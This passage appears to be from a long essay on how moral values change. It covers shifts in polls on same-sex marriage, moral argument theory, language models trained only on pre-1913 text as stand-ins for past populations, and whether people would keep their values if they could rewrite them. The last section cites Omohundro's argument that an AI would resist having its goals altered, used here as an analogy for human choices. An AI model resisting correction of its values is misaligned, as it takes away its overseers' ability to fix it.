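Most of the reversal occurred among Republicans. Their support for legal same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% now. Their moral acceptance fell by 21 points over the same period, to 35%, about its level between 2005 and 2014. Independents moved less, and Democrats hardly at all. Some of the fall among Republicans may come from changes in who identifies with the party, since its average falls when supporters of gay marriage leave, even if nobody changes their mind. But such changes can't explain the national decline.

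People probably became more accepting of same-sex relationships partly because their factual beliefs changed. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973. As more gay people came out, other Americans learned that a brother or a colleague was gay, and could compare what they had heard with somebody they knew. The fall in acceptance among Republicans after 2022 is harder to explain this way, because it is hard to think of a fact that they learned and Democrats didn't. Moral acceptance of birth control also fell after 2022, which suggests a broader change of mood.

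### Changing minds and changing generations

Some of the long rise came from people changing their minds and some from younger generations replacing older ones. Analysts separate the two by fitting an equation to many years of surveys:

support = constant + m·(survey year) + g·(birth year)

The number m is how much support rises each year among people born at the same time. The number g is how much more supportive each birth year is than the one before it, when both answer the same survey.

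Suppose m is 1 percentage point, g is 0.4, and the surveys are 20 years apart. If people are living longer, the average adult in the second survey was born less than 20 years after the average adult in the first. Say the difference is 15 years. People who changed their minds then contribute 1 × 20 = 20 points to the rise in support, and the replacement of generations contributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. About three-quarters of the 26-point rise therefore came from changed minds.

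Dawn Baunach (2012) applied this method to Americans' attitudes to same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 and found that most of the rise in support came from people changing their minds. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* similarly concludes that American moral opinion in general has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain. Such changes of mind are unusual, given Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most attitudes return to a settled baseline.

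The General Social Survey mostly questions different people each time, so m measures only a generation's net movement and misses individual changes that cancel out. The equation also can't separate the effects of aging from those of changing times, because people born in 1950 are twenty years older in a survey taken twenty years later. Aging is unlikely to explain the recent reversal, though, because people don't age much in four years. Replacement can't explain it either, since younger generations have generally been more supportive and should have pushed the average up.

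Baunach's result implies that many people who approved of same-sex marriage had once disapproved of it. Either their values changed in adulthood, or they drew a new conclusion from values they already had.

### Opinions that are easier to defend

Moral argument theory explains how the second of these could happen. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives. If arguments of the first kind mostly favour one side of an issue, that side has an "argument advantage" and should slowly win.

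Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a model. Let *l* be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, *c* the share of conservatives who do, and P the share of the whole population. In each period,

change in *l* = r·[(1 − *l*)·P − (1 − a)·*l*·(1 − P)]

change in *c* = r·(P − *c*)

Here r combines the chance of hearing an argument with the chance that it persuades, and a is the size of the advantage, between 0 and 1. The first term in the brackets counts liberals who move to the advantaged opinion. The second counts liberals who leave it, and the advantage shrinks that number.

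Suppose half the population is liberal, both groups start at 50%, r is 0.1 and a is 0.4. Liberals gain 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.15) = 0.01, so they rise to 51%. Conservatives don't move at first, because arguments in both directions persuade them equally well. But P is now 50.5%, so in the next period they hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often than its rival and rise to 50.05%. After many steps, both groups have moved a long way.

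In this model, the public verdict can reverse even though people respond to the same considerations throughout and no human limit has loosened. The theory therefore suggests that a constant core drives moral change, which would fit the intrinsic reading well.

The first large test, by Strimling and others in 2019, used the General Social Survey from 1972 onwards. According to Souza's *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (2020), the liberal position had the argument advantage on 64 of the test's 74 issues, and opinion moved towards the liberal position on 58. The size of the advantage explained half of the variation in how opinion changed (a correlation of about 0.7). Souza found the same general pattern in Brazil.

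To measure the advantage, researchers give people a moral question and a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ask which could support each answer. In an example from *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022), someone who thinks that two of the four widely accepted kinds of argument support "yes" and one supports "no" gives "yes" an advantage of ½ − ¼ = 0.25. The researchers then average these scores over everyone who rated the question.

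The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. Across all the data, the argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with the direction and speed of change. The table shows some of the issues, and its last column gives the change in log odds, where odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who don't.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change per decade (log odds) |
|---|---|---|
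| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | 0.14 |
| Legal immigrants should have citizens' rights | 0.47 | −0.24 |

A change of 0.64 multiplies the odds by about 1.9, so if 25% of people in a country accept homosexuality, about 39% would ten years later.

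The correlation is impressive for something as complicated as world opinion, but it rests on fewer than 33 separate tests. Among the 33 issues, homosexuality, premarital sex and extramarital sex each appear twice because two international surveys covered them.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) also tested the theory by forecasting. They used polls up to 2010 to estimate what Americans would think about 63 issues in 2018. Their typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. However, they also used argument ratings from research published in 2021, so nobody could have made these forecasts in 2010.

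### A constant core, or the arguments of the day

The dates of the ratings are a serious problem for inferring a constant core. Strimling and colleagues collected their ratings recently, from Americans and Greeks, and applied them to changes that began in the 1980s. Suppose people in 1980 thought harm and fairness counted against accepting homosexuality, and changed their minds about this as they came to accept it. Today's ratings would still match the direction of change, but only because the ratings had changed too.

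There is some evidence that this happened. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* lists homosexuality among the things people have condemned as harmful, and cites the singer Anita Bryant, whose organisation, Save Our Children, campaigned in 1977 against a Florida county's ban on discrimination against gay people. A voter who believed her would presumably have ticked the harm argument for Bryant's side of the question.

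Supporters of the theory can point out that the ratings hardly depend on who gives them. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) found similar ratings among men and women, young and old, and liberals and conservatives. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, ratings by liberals and by conservatives correlated at 0.92, though the two groups disagree about many of the issues themselves. So people aren't simply crediting their own side with the good arguments. But all the raters live in the same period and have heard the same debates. A conservative today may simply have learned from those debates that opponents of gay marriage usually appeal to tradition.

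Older texts could help settle this. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an unpublished essay defending sex between men on the grounds that it harmed nobody. The harm argument was therefore available to the side that people now think it supports two centuries before most people accepted it. Bentham was too independent a thinker for his essay to show how his contemporaries would have judged the arguments, but researchers could code the arguments in newspapers and sermons from before a change in opinion and see which side had the advantage then.

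Arguments may also follow opinions. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes a study in which people debating women's control over their own bodies often used arguments about harm strategically, rather than because harm had led them to their view. If this is common, people agree on harm as the respectable thing to argue about. Such arguments could still drive change, since they may persuade listeners even if the speaker doesn't believe them. But the "core" would then be partly a rule about what people can say in public.

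Two rows of the table fit the theory badly. Approval of parents beating children rose, although arguments about harm count against it. Support for giving legal immigrants the rights of citizens fell, although arguments about fairness count in its favour. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this support fell because rising immigration made people worry about its economic and social effects, which the theory leaves out.

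The result for immigrants also exposes a gap in the theory. Everyone may find fairness persuasive in every century, but that doesn't settle whom it protects. "Treat people fairly" supports equal rights for immigrants only if immigrants are among the people owed fairness. Slaveholders also argued from fairness when they demanded compensation for the loss of their slaves. Parliament paid them £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

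### Concern that depends on safety

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) propose that evolution left humans with a moral disposition that depends on their conditions. Where people meet signs of danger from outsiders, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources, they tend to develop a morality that favours their own group. Where life is safe, they can develop one that includes strangers. Some water fleas respond to danger in a comparable way, growing a protective helmet only when the water carries chemical traces of predators. A flea with a helmet may have the same genes as one without.

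A small formula shows what would stay constant. Let w be the weight someone gives to a stranger's interests, compared with 1 for a neighbour's, and let T be how threatened she feels, from 0 to 1:

w = 0.9 − 0.8·T

She gives the stranger a weight of 0.1 when T is 1 and 0.7 when T falls to 0.25. Someone who measured only w would report that her values had changed greatly, though the 0.9 and the 0.8 stayed the same.

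Under this possibility, what people care about depends on their conditions, as in the limits reading, but something in them stays fixed, as in the intrinsic reading. Its distinct prediction is that concern should narrow again if danger returns, even among people who remember everything they learned while they were safe.

A constant disposition, like Stigler and Becker's constant tastes, could explain anything if its defenders could choose the triggers afterwards. Buchanan and Powell name their triggers in advance, so we can compare them with the historical record.

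British abolition is mixed evidence for the theory. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually. War with revolutionary France began the next year, many Britons came to associate reform with the violence in Paris and Saint-Domingue, and the campaign collapsed, as the theory would predict. Yet Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, while Britain was at war with Napoleon. A defender of the theory could reply that Britons had felt much safer since the naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805, but explanations like this are easy to find after the fact.

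The American surveys are also ambiguous. Disapproval of same-sex relations rose slightly in the 1980s, during the AIDS epidemic, which fits the theory. The recent reversal is harder to explain by danger, because Republicans and Democrats have lived through the same epidemic and the same economy. Gallup notes that it came as conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programmes. Buchanan and Powell can allow for this, since they think leaders can provoke the same response by persuading people that outsiders threaten them. But a researcher would then need to know how threatened people felt before their opinions changed. It would support the theory if Republicans felt threatened before they withdrew their approval, but if they followed their party and mentioned the threat later, they would only be justifying the change.

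The theory makes no simple prediction about people with much greater powers, because more power does not always make people safer. Someone who could not be harmed would have no reason to narrow her concern, and might be more generous to strangers than anyone alive. But if everyone's powers grew together, people might have more to fear from one another, and the same disposition would then make them care about fewer people.

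## Finding out what people in the past valued

Prior endorsement is hard to measure because hardly anyone asked people about a moral change before it happened. Gallup began polling Americans only in the 1930s, and pollsters have mostly asked about the controversies of the day. Researchers who want to know what a farmer's wife in 1700 would have thought of a marriage without children must infer it from writing of her time or build a substitute for her that can answer new questions.

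### Counting moral words

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, tracked 304 moral words and word stems from 1900 to 2007 in Google's collection of English books. They used other psychologists' lists, with one set of general moral words, such as "good" and "evil", and five sets about harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. For each word, they gave the year of its greatest use a score of 100 and scored every other year as a percentage of that. This kept common words like "good" from outweighing rare ones like "righteous" when they averaged the scores in each set.

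General moral words and words about purity became much less common until about 1980, then recovered. Words about group loyalty became more common throughout the century, and words about harm did after 1980. Words about authority peaked in the late 1960s. Wheeler and colleagues found no general shift from a morality of social order to one of individual rights.

Word counts measure how often writers mention something, not whether they approve of it, so the fall in purity words may not mean that people valued purity less. The peak for authority was sharpest among words for defying it, such as "disobey" and "rebel". Authority was in dispute in 1968, so people wrote about it. In a society where everyone obeyed, writers might have had little reason to mention it.

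Words also change in meaning and use. The loyalty set includes "group", which scientists use constantly, and some researchers think that Google's collection contains more scientific writing as the century goes on. When Wheeler and colleagues split the fairness words into two random halves, one half tended to rise when the other fell. The study therefore provides little evidence about fairness, the value most often at issue in arguments about moral change.

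### Love stories and wills

Baumard and colleagues (2022), in *The cultural evolution of love in literary history*, studied whole stories, using a database of fiction from 19 regions and 77 periods over 3,800 years, from the Bronze Age to early modern times. Romantic elements became more common across Europe and Asia during the last thousand years, as they had earlier in ancient Greece, Rome and classical India. Love stories were also more common in richer societies.

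To test whether prosperity was the cause, Baumard and colleagues used the heavy plough, which enriched some parts of medieval Europe more than others. They compared how much fiction changed in the regions that gained most with how much it changed elsewhere over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all the regions equally. They also used statistical models to separate the effect of prosperity from the effect of cultures copying one another.

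Even if prosperity was the cause, the result fits both readings. People may have come to care more about love as they grew richer, or they may always have cared about it but had more urgent things to tell stories about, such as famine.

The method also assumes that fiction reflects what matters to its audience. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, which analyses 847 plays from 1550 to 1800, makes the same assumption openly. It supports the assumption partly with a finding that people who enjoy romantic fiction tend to have longer and closer relationships. But those people are modern readers with a vast choice of books, whereas medieval poets often wrote what a patron would pay for. Prosperity also changes the audience. If merchants' wives learn to read and start buying books, love stories may become more common even though nobody's feelings about love have changed.

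Some records bring us closer to ordinary people. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe research on proverbs during British industrialisation, and research on British wills from 1300 to 1850 that tries to separate sincere religious faith from convention. A will is good evidence of what someone valued, because money left to a church can't also go to a son. But people with nothing to leave rarely made wills.

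There are far too many such documents for historians to read, so researchers increasingly use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. These also make mistakes. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares a modern model's labels for paragraphs from seventeenth-century books with labels assigned by people. The model was worst at recognising irony. A program with this weakness might treat Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal* as a sincere argument for eating babies. Models also make more errors on more archaic language, so an apparent change in people's values over time could be only a change in the error rate.

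### Building a model that stops in 1913

Old books only cover questions their writers considered. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposed training language models on the writing of past societies, then questioning the models as psychologists question volunteers. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes the researchers' suggestion that answers from such "faux individuals" could reflect the psychology of those societies.

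The easiest approach is to tell a modern model to write like someone from the past. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that this didn't produce prose that matched the period. When they trained a modern model further on old prose, its output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell it from real period writing. ProgressGym, a project that Qiu and others released in 2024, also trained modern models further on texts from particular centuries, so its models may retain modern assumptions.

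Several teams have since trained models from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, whose versions have cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Another model, Talkie, has a cut-off of 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built a third, TypewriterLM, and explain how in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

They first collected English texts from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% came from books in Harvard's library, and the rest included parliamentary debates and London trial records. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. They then trained the model to predict the next word in this collection, which contains about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

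A model at this stage can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Developers usually improve it with sample answers from people or a modern AI system, which would bring back modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues instead drew their sample answers from the old books. They rejected any answer containing a word that wasn't in the source passage, except for a short list of common words such as "the". The questions are a weaker point because a modern AI system wrote the first thousand, which people then reviewed.

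### How later knowledge gets in

Luo and colleagues looked for leaks by asking several historical models about events from 1700 to 2025. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, larger set of sample answers | 20.3% | 0.6% |
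| TypewriterLM, smaller set of sample answers | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, after training to answer questions | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Leaks look rare, but TypewriterLM also failed on about four-fifths of the events its training should have covered, so its training text may contain some later facts that don't show up in its answers.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues. These often list a journal under the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be given a Victorian date. Talkie also correctly identified the American president in 1936, six years after its cut-off.

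Leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. If a model trained only on text up to 1913 describes the Civil Rights Act, later material has clearly leaked in. If it completes a sentence about segregation with disapproval, the source could be a modern book included by mistake or one of the many people who disapproved at the time. Luo and colleagues also warn that modern attitudes get in when developers use a modern AI system to grade a historical model's answers. That would be especially damaging here, because the grader might favour the moral judgments whose history we want to trace.

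Even without leaks, a model can only reflect the texts that survive. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* distinguishes claims about texts, claims about public discussion and claims about what a population believed, and argues that these models don't simulate past populations. Claims of prior endorsement are of the third kind. The enslaved majority in eighteenth-century Jamaica, for example, wrote very few of the island's surviving texts. In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested weighting the answers to allow for such bias and checking them against other historical records. Weighting can give more influence to views that few texts record, but it can't recover views that nobody wrote down.

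### Putting a moral question to it

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) worked out a way to get moral judgments from Talkie. They took questions from old polls, including one from 1936 about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence without explicitly moral words, and the model completed it with a verdict and a reason.

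A model can give different answers each time, so the researchers collected many and chose one, usually from the most common position. This suited their game, in which living people guessed the model's answer. A test of prior endorsement would need the full spread of answers, because a society split 55 to 45 is very different from one in which nearly everyone agrees.

The 240 participants talked with either Talkie or a modern model. The Talkie group's rating of how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 out of 7 before the session to 4.66 afterwards, while the other group's ratings barely changed. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model can't establish what people in the past believed. But a session of about 22 minutes changed participants' opinion of those people, so a convincing but inaccurate model could easily mislead the researchers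 who use it.

How researchers collect the answers also matters. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured how likely they were to produce the right answer, but commercial models did better when they had to write their own answers. No model was fully persuasive. Comparing the probabilities a historical model gives to fixed answers, such as "approve" and "disapprove", therefore seems safer than asking it for an essay.

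### Steady people in the wrong population

Someone might try to simulate a village of 1900 whose residents keep their opinions from one conversation to the next. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tried something similar with a present-day population. They gave about 1,200 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. Another AI model rated the values each one expressed on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression.

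| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted from the values they first expressed | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Moderate on both scales at the end (19.8% as assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-minded at the end (10.3% as assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The second row shows that the simulated people mostly held steady values, but more than half of them never clearly expressed the values they had been assigned. The last two rows compare the population's final values with the assigned ones, so most of the apparent shift was there from the start.

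So a simulated farmer who gives the same answer every time may still be wrong about what farmers thought. The shortage of moderates is also a particular problem for testing prior endorsement. Moderate people aren't necessarily undecided, but if a simulation also gave undecided people firm opinions, their values would seem to have settled a question they had left open.

### A study of married women's work

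A workable study needs a change that people wrote about freely and for which some real answers survive. Contraception is a poor choice because American law restricted what people could mail about it from 1873. Abolition is little better because most of the text in TypewriterLM's collection dates from after Britain ended its slave trade.

Paid work by married women is a more promising case. Gallup asked about it in 1936, and Americans later became much more accepting of it. Over the same period, a limit on wives' time also loosened. Before families had electric appliances, washing, cooking and childcare took up most of a wife's week.

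The researchers would start by publishing a list of what opponents might have cared about. Opponents might have wanted children to be well looked after, or scarce jobs to go to families with no other wage, or they might have thought that a wife belongs at home whatever the consequences. Concern for children would count as the same value before and after the change if people preferred well-cared-for children to neglected ones, whoever did the caring. The belief that a wife belongs at home would count as a value in its own right only if people still objected to her absence when it did no harm. Historians should check the list against letters and sermons of the time, because modern researchers may leave out values that have faded, as Armstrong left out chastity.

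Each model would then judge three versions of the same case:

- The plain version describes a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her.
- The informed version adds that machines do most of the housework, the children are thriving, and her job doesn't put anybody else out of work.
- The control version adds equally pleasant details that shouldn't matter, such as a garden and a new telephone.

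The control is needed because a longer, more cheerful description might raise approval by itself. The informed version must leave out arguments for equality and any hint of what later generations concluded. Further versions should add the facts one at a time to show which ones matter.

TypewriterLM, Talkie and the 1913 version of Ranke-4B would each answer dozens of wordings of every version, with "approve" listed first in half of them. The researchers would record the probability of each answer. They would also give the informed version to a sample of living people and calculate

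share explained = (I − C) / (L − C)

where I is approval of the informed version by the historical models, C is their approval of the control version, and L is approval of the informed version by living people. If C is 30%, I is 75% and L is 90%, the share explained is 45/60, or 75%. The facts would then account for three-quarters of the difference between past and present.

The researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean. The cut-offs below are arbitrary, but choosing them early prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

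| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| At least two-thirds explained, with consistent answers across wordings | The intrinsic reading, since people already had values that supported the later verdict |
| At most one-third explained, with consistent objections even when nobody is harmed | The limits reading, provided that the timing fits |
| Answers that change with the wording | Armstrong's later view that old values were never fully clear |
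| Anything in between | Neither |

The condition about timing matters because a feminist movement could have changed people's values even if housework had not become easier. To check this, researchers could compare letters to local newspapers in towns that got electricity at different dates. If letter writers stopped saying that a wife belongs at home soon after electricity arrived in each town, and not before, the loosened limit would be a more likely cause. The comparison would have to allow for wealth, since richer towns probably got electricity first.

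### Reasons to throw the results away

The models should pass two tests before anyone looks at the main results. First, their answers to plain questions should come close to what Americans told Gallup in the late 1930s on a dozen issues. This test isn't fair for the versions of Ranke-4B with later cut-offs, because newspapers printed Gallup's results and the models may have learned them. Models with earlier cut-offs will still match the polls imperfectly, because the Depression came between their cut-offs and the polls and probably hardened opinion against wives who worked.

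In the second test, the researchers would measure the effect of leaks by training another copy of one model with a small, known amount of modern writing mixed in. If one modern page in a thousand noticeably raised approval of working wives, even a slight leak in the original could have produced the result.

The study should also include what real people wrote. Many American school boards dismissed women teachers who married, and some of the boards' minutes and the letters of protest survive. Two readers who don't know when these documents were written could use the published list to sort the reasons given in them. If a board said it wanted to save jobs for men, we could check whether it hired married women again once teachers were scarce. That would be close to a real version of the informed question. If the models' results differed from the letters, we should trust the letters more.

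Even if a model passed both tests, its answer to the most important question would not be validated. Its answer to the plain question can be checked against Gallup's results, but nobody in 1936 polled Americans about a household with thriving children and machines to do the washing. The model would have to extrapolate from old attitudes to a case people had hardly considered, and there may be more than one reasonable way to do that. A share of 60% would therefore mean very little, but one of 95% or 5% would be worth taking seriously if it was consistent with the letters.

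Researchers can avoid simulated respondents if they study a change that hasn't happened yet. Artificial wombs, for example, would separate having a child from being pregnant, two things that most mothers have never had to weigh against each other. Researchers could ask people now which they value, describe a safe and affordable artificial womb to half of them, and ask everyone the same questions again if the technology arrives. That might take decades, but the earlier answers would come from people who really didn't know what would happen.

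## Whether people would keep their values if they could change them

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about who would take a pill that rewrites desires. The best argument that human values are themselves stable, rather than only looking stable because of human limits, is that people with full control over their values would mostly leave them alone, because they would have to use their current values to decide whether to change them.

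### Why Gandhi refuses

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then kill people, and he doesn't want anyone killed. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a machine that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The machine would try to stop the arsonist because the change would lead it to destroy books instead of collecting them, which it currently considers a terrible result.

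If V stands for someone's present values, she should accept a change to them only if

V(the future if she changes) > V(the future if she doesn't)

A person choosing whether to change their values judges both options by their current values, V. If Gandhi took a pill that made him want to murder, he might be delighted with it afterwards. That delight doesn't count in favour of taking the pill, because Gandhi doesn't value a murderer's satisfaction when he makes the choice.

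This supports the intrinsic reading's claim that greater intelligence and self-control would protect people's values. But the argument applies equally to bad values, so a torturer with the same powers would refuse a pill that made him gentle.

Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent surrounded by enemies might gain by coming to really want revenge and letting them know, since they would then leave it alone. A peaceful woman among bullies could have the same reason to become less peaceful.

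When applied to people, the argument also assumes that they know what they value, can foresee what a change would do, and make the decision only once, none of which can be taken for granted.

People's values are often unclear because they conflict. A man who is ashamed of envying his brother would take a pill to end the envy. His envy isn't reflectively stable, meaning he wouldn't keep it if he could understand and rewrite it, but his love for his brother probably is. So the argument predicts that people would change their values a good deal, keeping the ones that their other values support.

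The values people kept could depend on their state of mind when they first made changes. Suppose a woman loves danger and also values caution, and each makes her disapprove of the other. If she edits herself just after a friend has died climbing, she might remove her love of danger, and afterwards she would have no desire to restore it. After a dull winter, she might have removed her caution instead. Either result would be stable, so two people who started with the same values could end up permanently different, as in the attractor model. Omohundro's argument explains why each would then keep her remaining values, but not which values those would be.

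### A million dollars a dose

In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tested the assumption that people would decide only once whether to change their values. He imagined offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. Gandhi accepts because he could save lives with the money and would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, and he then receives the same offer again.

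Alexander supposed that each Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself who is 5 percentage points less reluctant to murder, but no further. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with 90%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance left.

Whether he really slides all the way depends on exactly what the pills change. Suppose the original Gandhi thinks that the harm from taking n pills is as bad as losing 0.1 × n² million dollars. (The formula is invented, but it makes early pills nearly harmless and later ones much worse.)

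| Pills taken | Money gained ($ million) | Harm, as the original Gandhi counts it | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The original Gandhi does best by stopping at five pills. But if each later Gandhi measures the harm from his own starting point, as Alexander's rule implies, every round of five looks like a gain of 2.5. After twenty rounds, the original Gandhi would count a loss of 900.

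Suppose the pills make Gandhi care less about harm but don't change his idea of how peaceful a person should be. After five pills, he gives harm 95% of its original weight. The sixth pill would add harm that he originally valued at $1.1 million and now values at $1.045 million, which is still more than the $1 million he would receive. He refuses it, stopping where the original Gandhi wanted to. So small doses take him past that point only if each one also resets his idea of how peaceful a person should be.

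People's standards probably do sometimes reset in this way. An official who has accepted a few lunches may judge a free holiday against the lunches rather than the rules she started with. But a Gandhi who saw the whole series coming could refuse the first pill. He could also do what Alexander suggested, and give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more than five. The Gandhi at 95% would resent this arrangement, but it would keep him from taking a sixth pill. The argument for stability therefore still holds for small doses if people can foresee the series and bind themselves in advance, but in ordinary life nobody tells them that a series is coming.

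### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee some changes at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. She also imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have done it all recommend it, but they are vampires now, and the person can't know what being a vampire is like without becoming one.

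The recommendation doesn't help, as a simple example shows. Suppose a woman gives her career a weight of 3 and children a weight of 1. A childless life would score 8 for career and 0 for children, and a life with children would score 4 and 8. By her present weights, the childless life is worth 24 and the life with children 20. If motherhood reversed her weights, the childless life would be worth 8 and the life with children 28. She would be glad she had children, but she would also have been content without them. Omohundro's rule tells her to remain childless. Paul argues that she can't fill in these numbers, because she doesn't know how much having children will mean to her or how it will change her weights.

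In his question to Armstrong, Turner avoided this difficulty by supposing that Armstrong understood what each pill would do. People have children, emigrate and take religious vows without that understanding, and many expect their priorities to change. Paul suggests that they may choose such an experience partly to discover who they will become. Her critics reply that people can learn a lot from parents who used to be like them. That is true, but those parents now judge by their new values.

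In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to acquire a value. One of her examples is a student who takes a music course because she wants to love classical music, which she doesn't yet enjoy. The student can't give the music's full value as her reason, since she hasn't grasped it. She has only a vague sense that something in it is worth loving, and she expects to understand her reason better once she loves the music.

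A defender of Omohundro's argument can say that the student already values becoming someone who loves music, so she is only following her present values. That is a fair description, but if people value growth for its own sake, their present values may give them reason to replace some of those values. We then can't conclude that people would keep their values just because they judge changes by the values they have now.

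### People who don't mind

Plenty of people expect to have different values at 80 than they had at 18, and they just shrug. Omohundro's machine would be alarmed.

Some of them may not be thinking of a change in values. A woman who expects to favour lower taxes once she has savings and grandchildren is predicting that her circumstances will change, but not her aims. Others may not mind a change because they don't really expect it. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people of all ages predict little change in themselves. But some seem to think their older selves are entitled to their own values, much as a friend would be. They don't judge the future by their present values alone, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

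Their tolerance surely has a limit. A woman who doesn't mind becoming more traditional would probably mind becoming cruel. But if each decade she tolerates only modest changes from the values she holds at the time, she is in the position of Alexander's Gandhi, and her values could change greatly over a very long life. This is a problem for the intrinsic reading in particular, because people who could easily prevent their values from drifting might not bother.

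### Pills for kindness

No drug can rewrite a person's values, but psychologists have asked people which of their traits they would alter with a drug. In four studies of healthy young people, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008, *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*) found that participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were.

According to *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants in a study of 19 traits considered reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness the most. Their most common worry about enhancement pills was no longer being authentic. Carter (2015), in *Putting a Price on Empathy*, reports that only 13% were willing to enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness, the lowest figures for any trait.

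Like Gandhi, these people refused to change, but he was refusing to become worse by his own standards, whereas they were refusing to become *better*. Someone who values kindness would seem to have every reason to want more of it. One explanation is that extra kindness can upset the balance between values. For example, a nurse might care equally about her patients and her children. A pill that doubled her concern for patients might keep her on the ward every evening, which by her current values would be neglecting her children. A pill that kept her from getting impatient at the end of a long shift would serve both concerns. Participants who are offered more "kindness" can't tell from the word which kind of change they would get.

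The refusals also depended on wording. When advertisements described a drug as enabling people's fundamental selves instead of enhancing them, participants no longer preferred to alter the less fundamental traits. Refusing a drug protects someone's values only if the refusal depends on what the drug would do to those values. Carter points out that the researchers tested the slogan with comfort in meeting new people, which participants had rated as less fundamental than kindness or empathy, so it might work less well for those traits. But if it does work for them, a good advertiser could overcome people's reluctance without changing the drug.

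A much larger experiment found a similar effect of wording. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, asked 5,556 Americans about imaginary implants and genetic treatments. About 53% said they would adopt the one they read about. Describing the same improvement as enhancing someone instead of restoring a lost ability lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. In the scenarios about health and productivity, about 28% said they would refuse however large the benefit. On the intrinsic reading, we would expect people to refuse changes to their deeply held values in this way, but these technologies were meant to improve people's looks, health or work, not to change what they cared about.

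Later research has asked related questions about moral traits without repeating the 2008 experiment. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin surveyed 800 people and 958 others who knew them well. Both groups wanted the 800 to change less in traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability or productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait the 800 already had. The acquaintances had no identity of their own to protect, so that motive doesn't explain their answers. They may have liked their friends' characters as they were, or may have been more bothered by their friends' anxiety.

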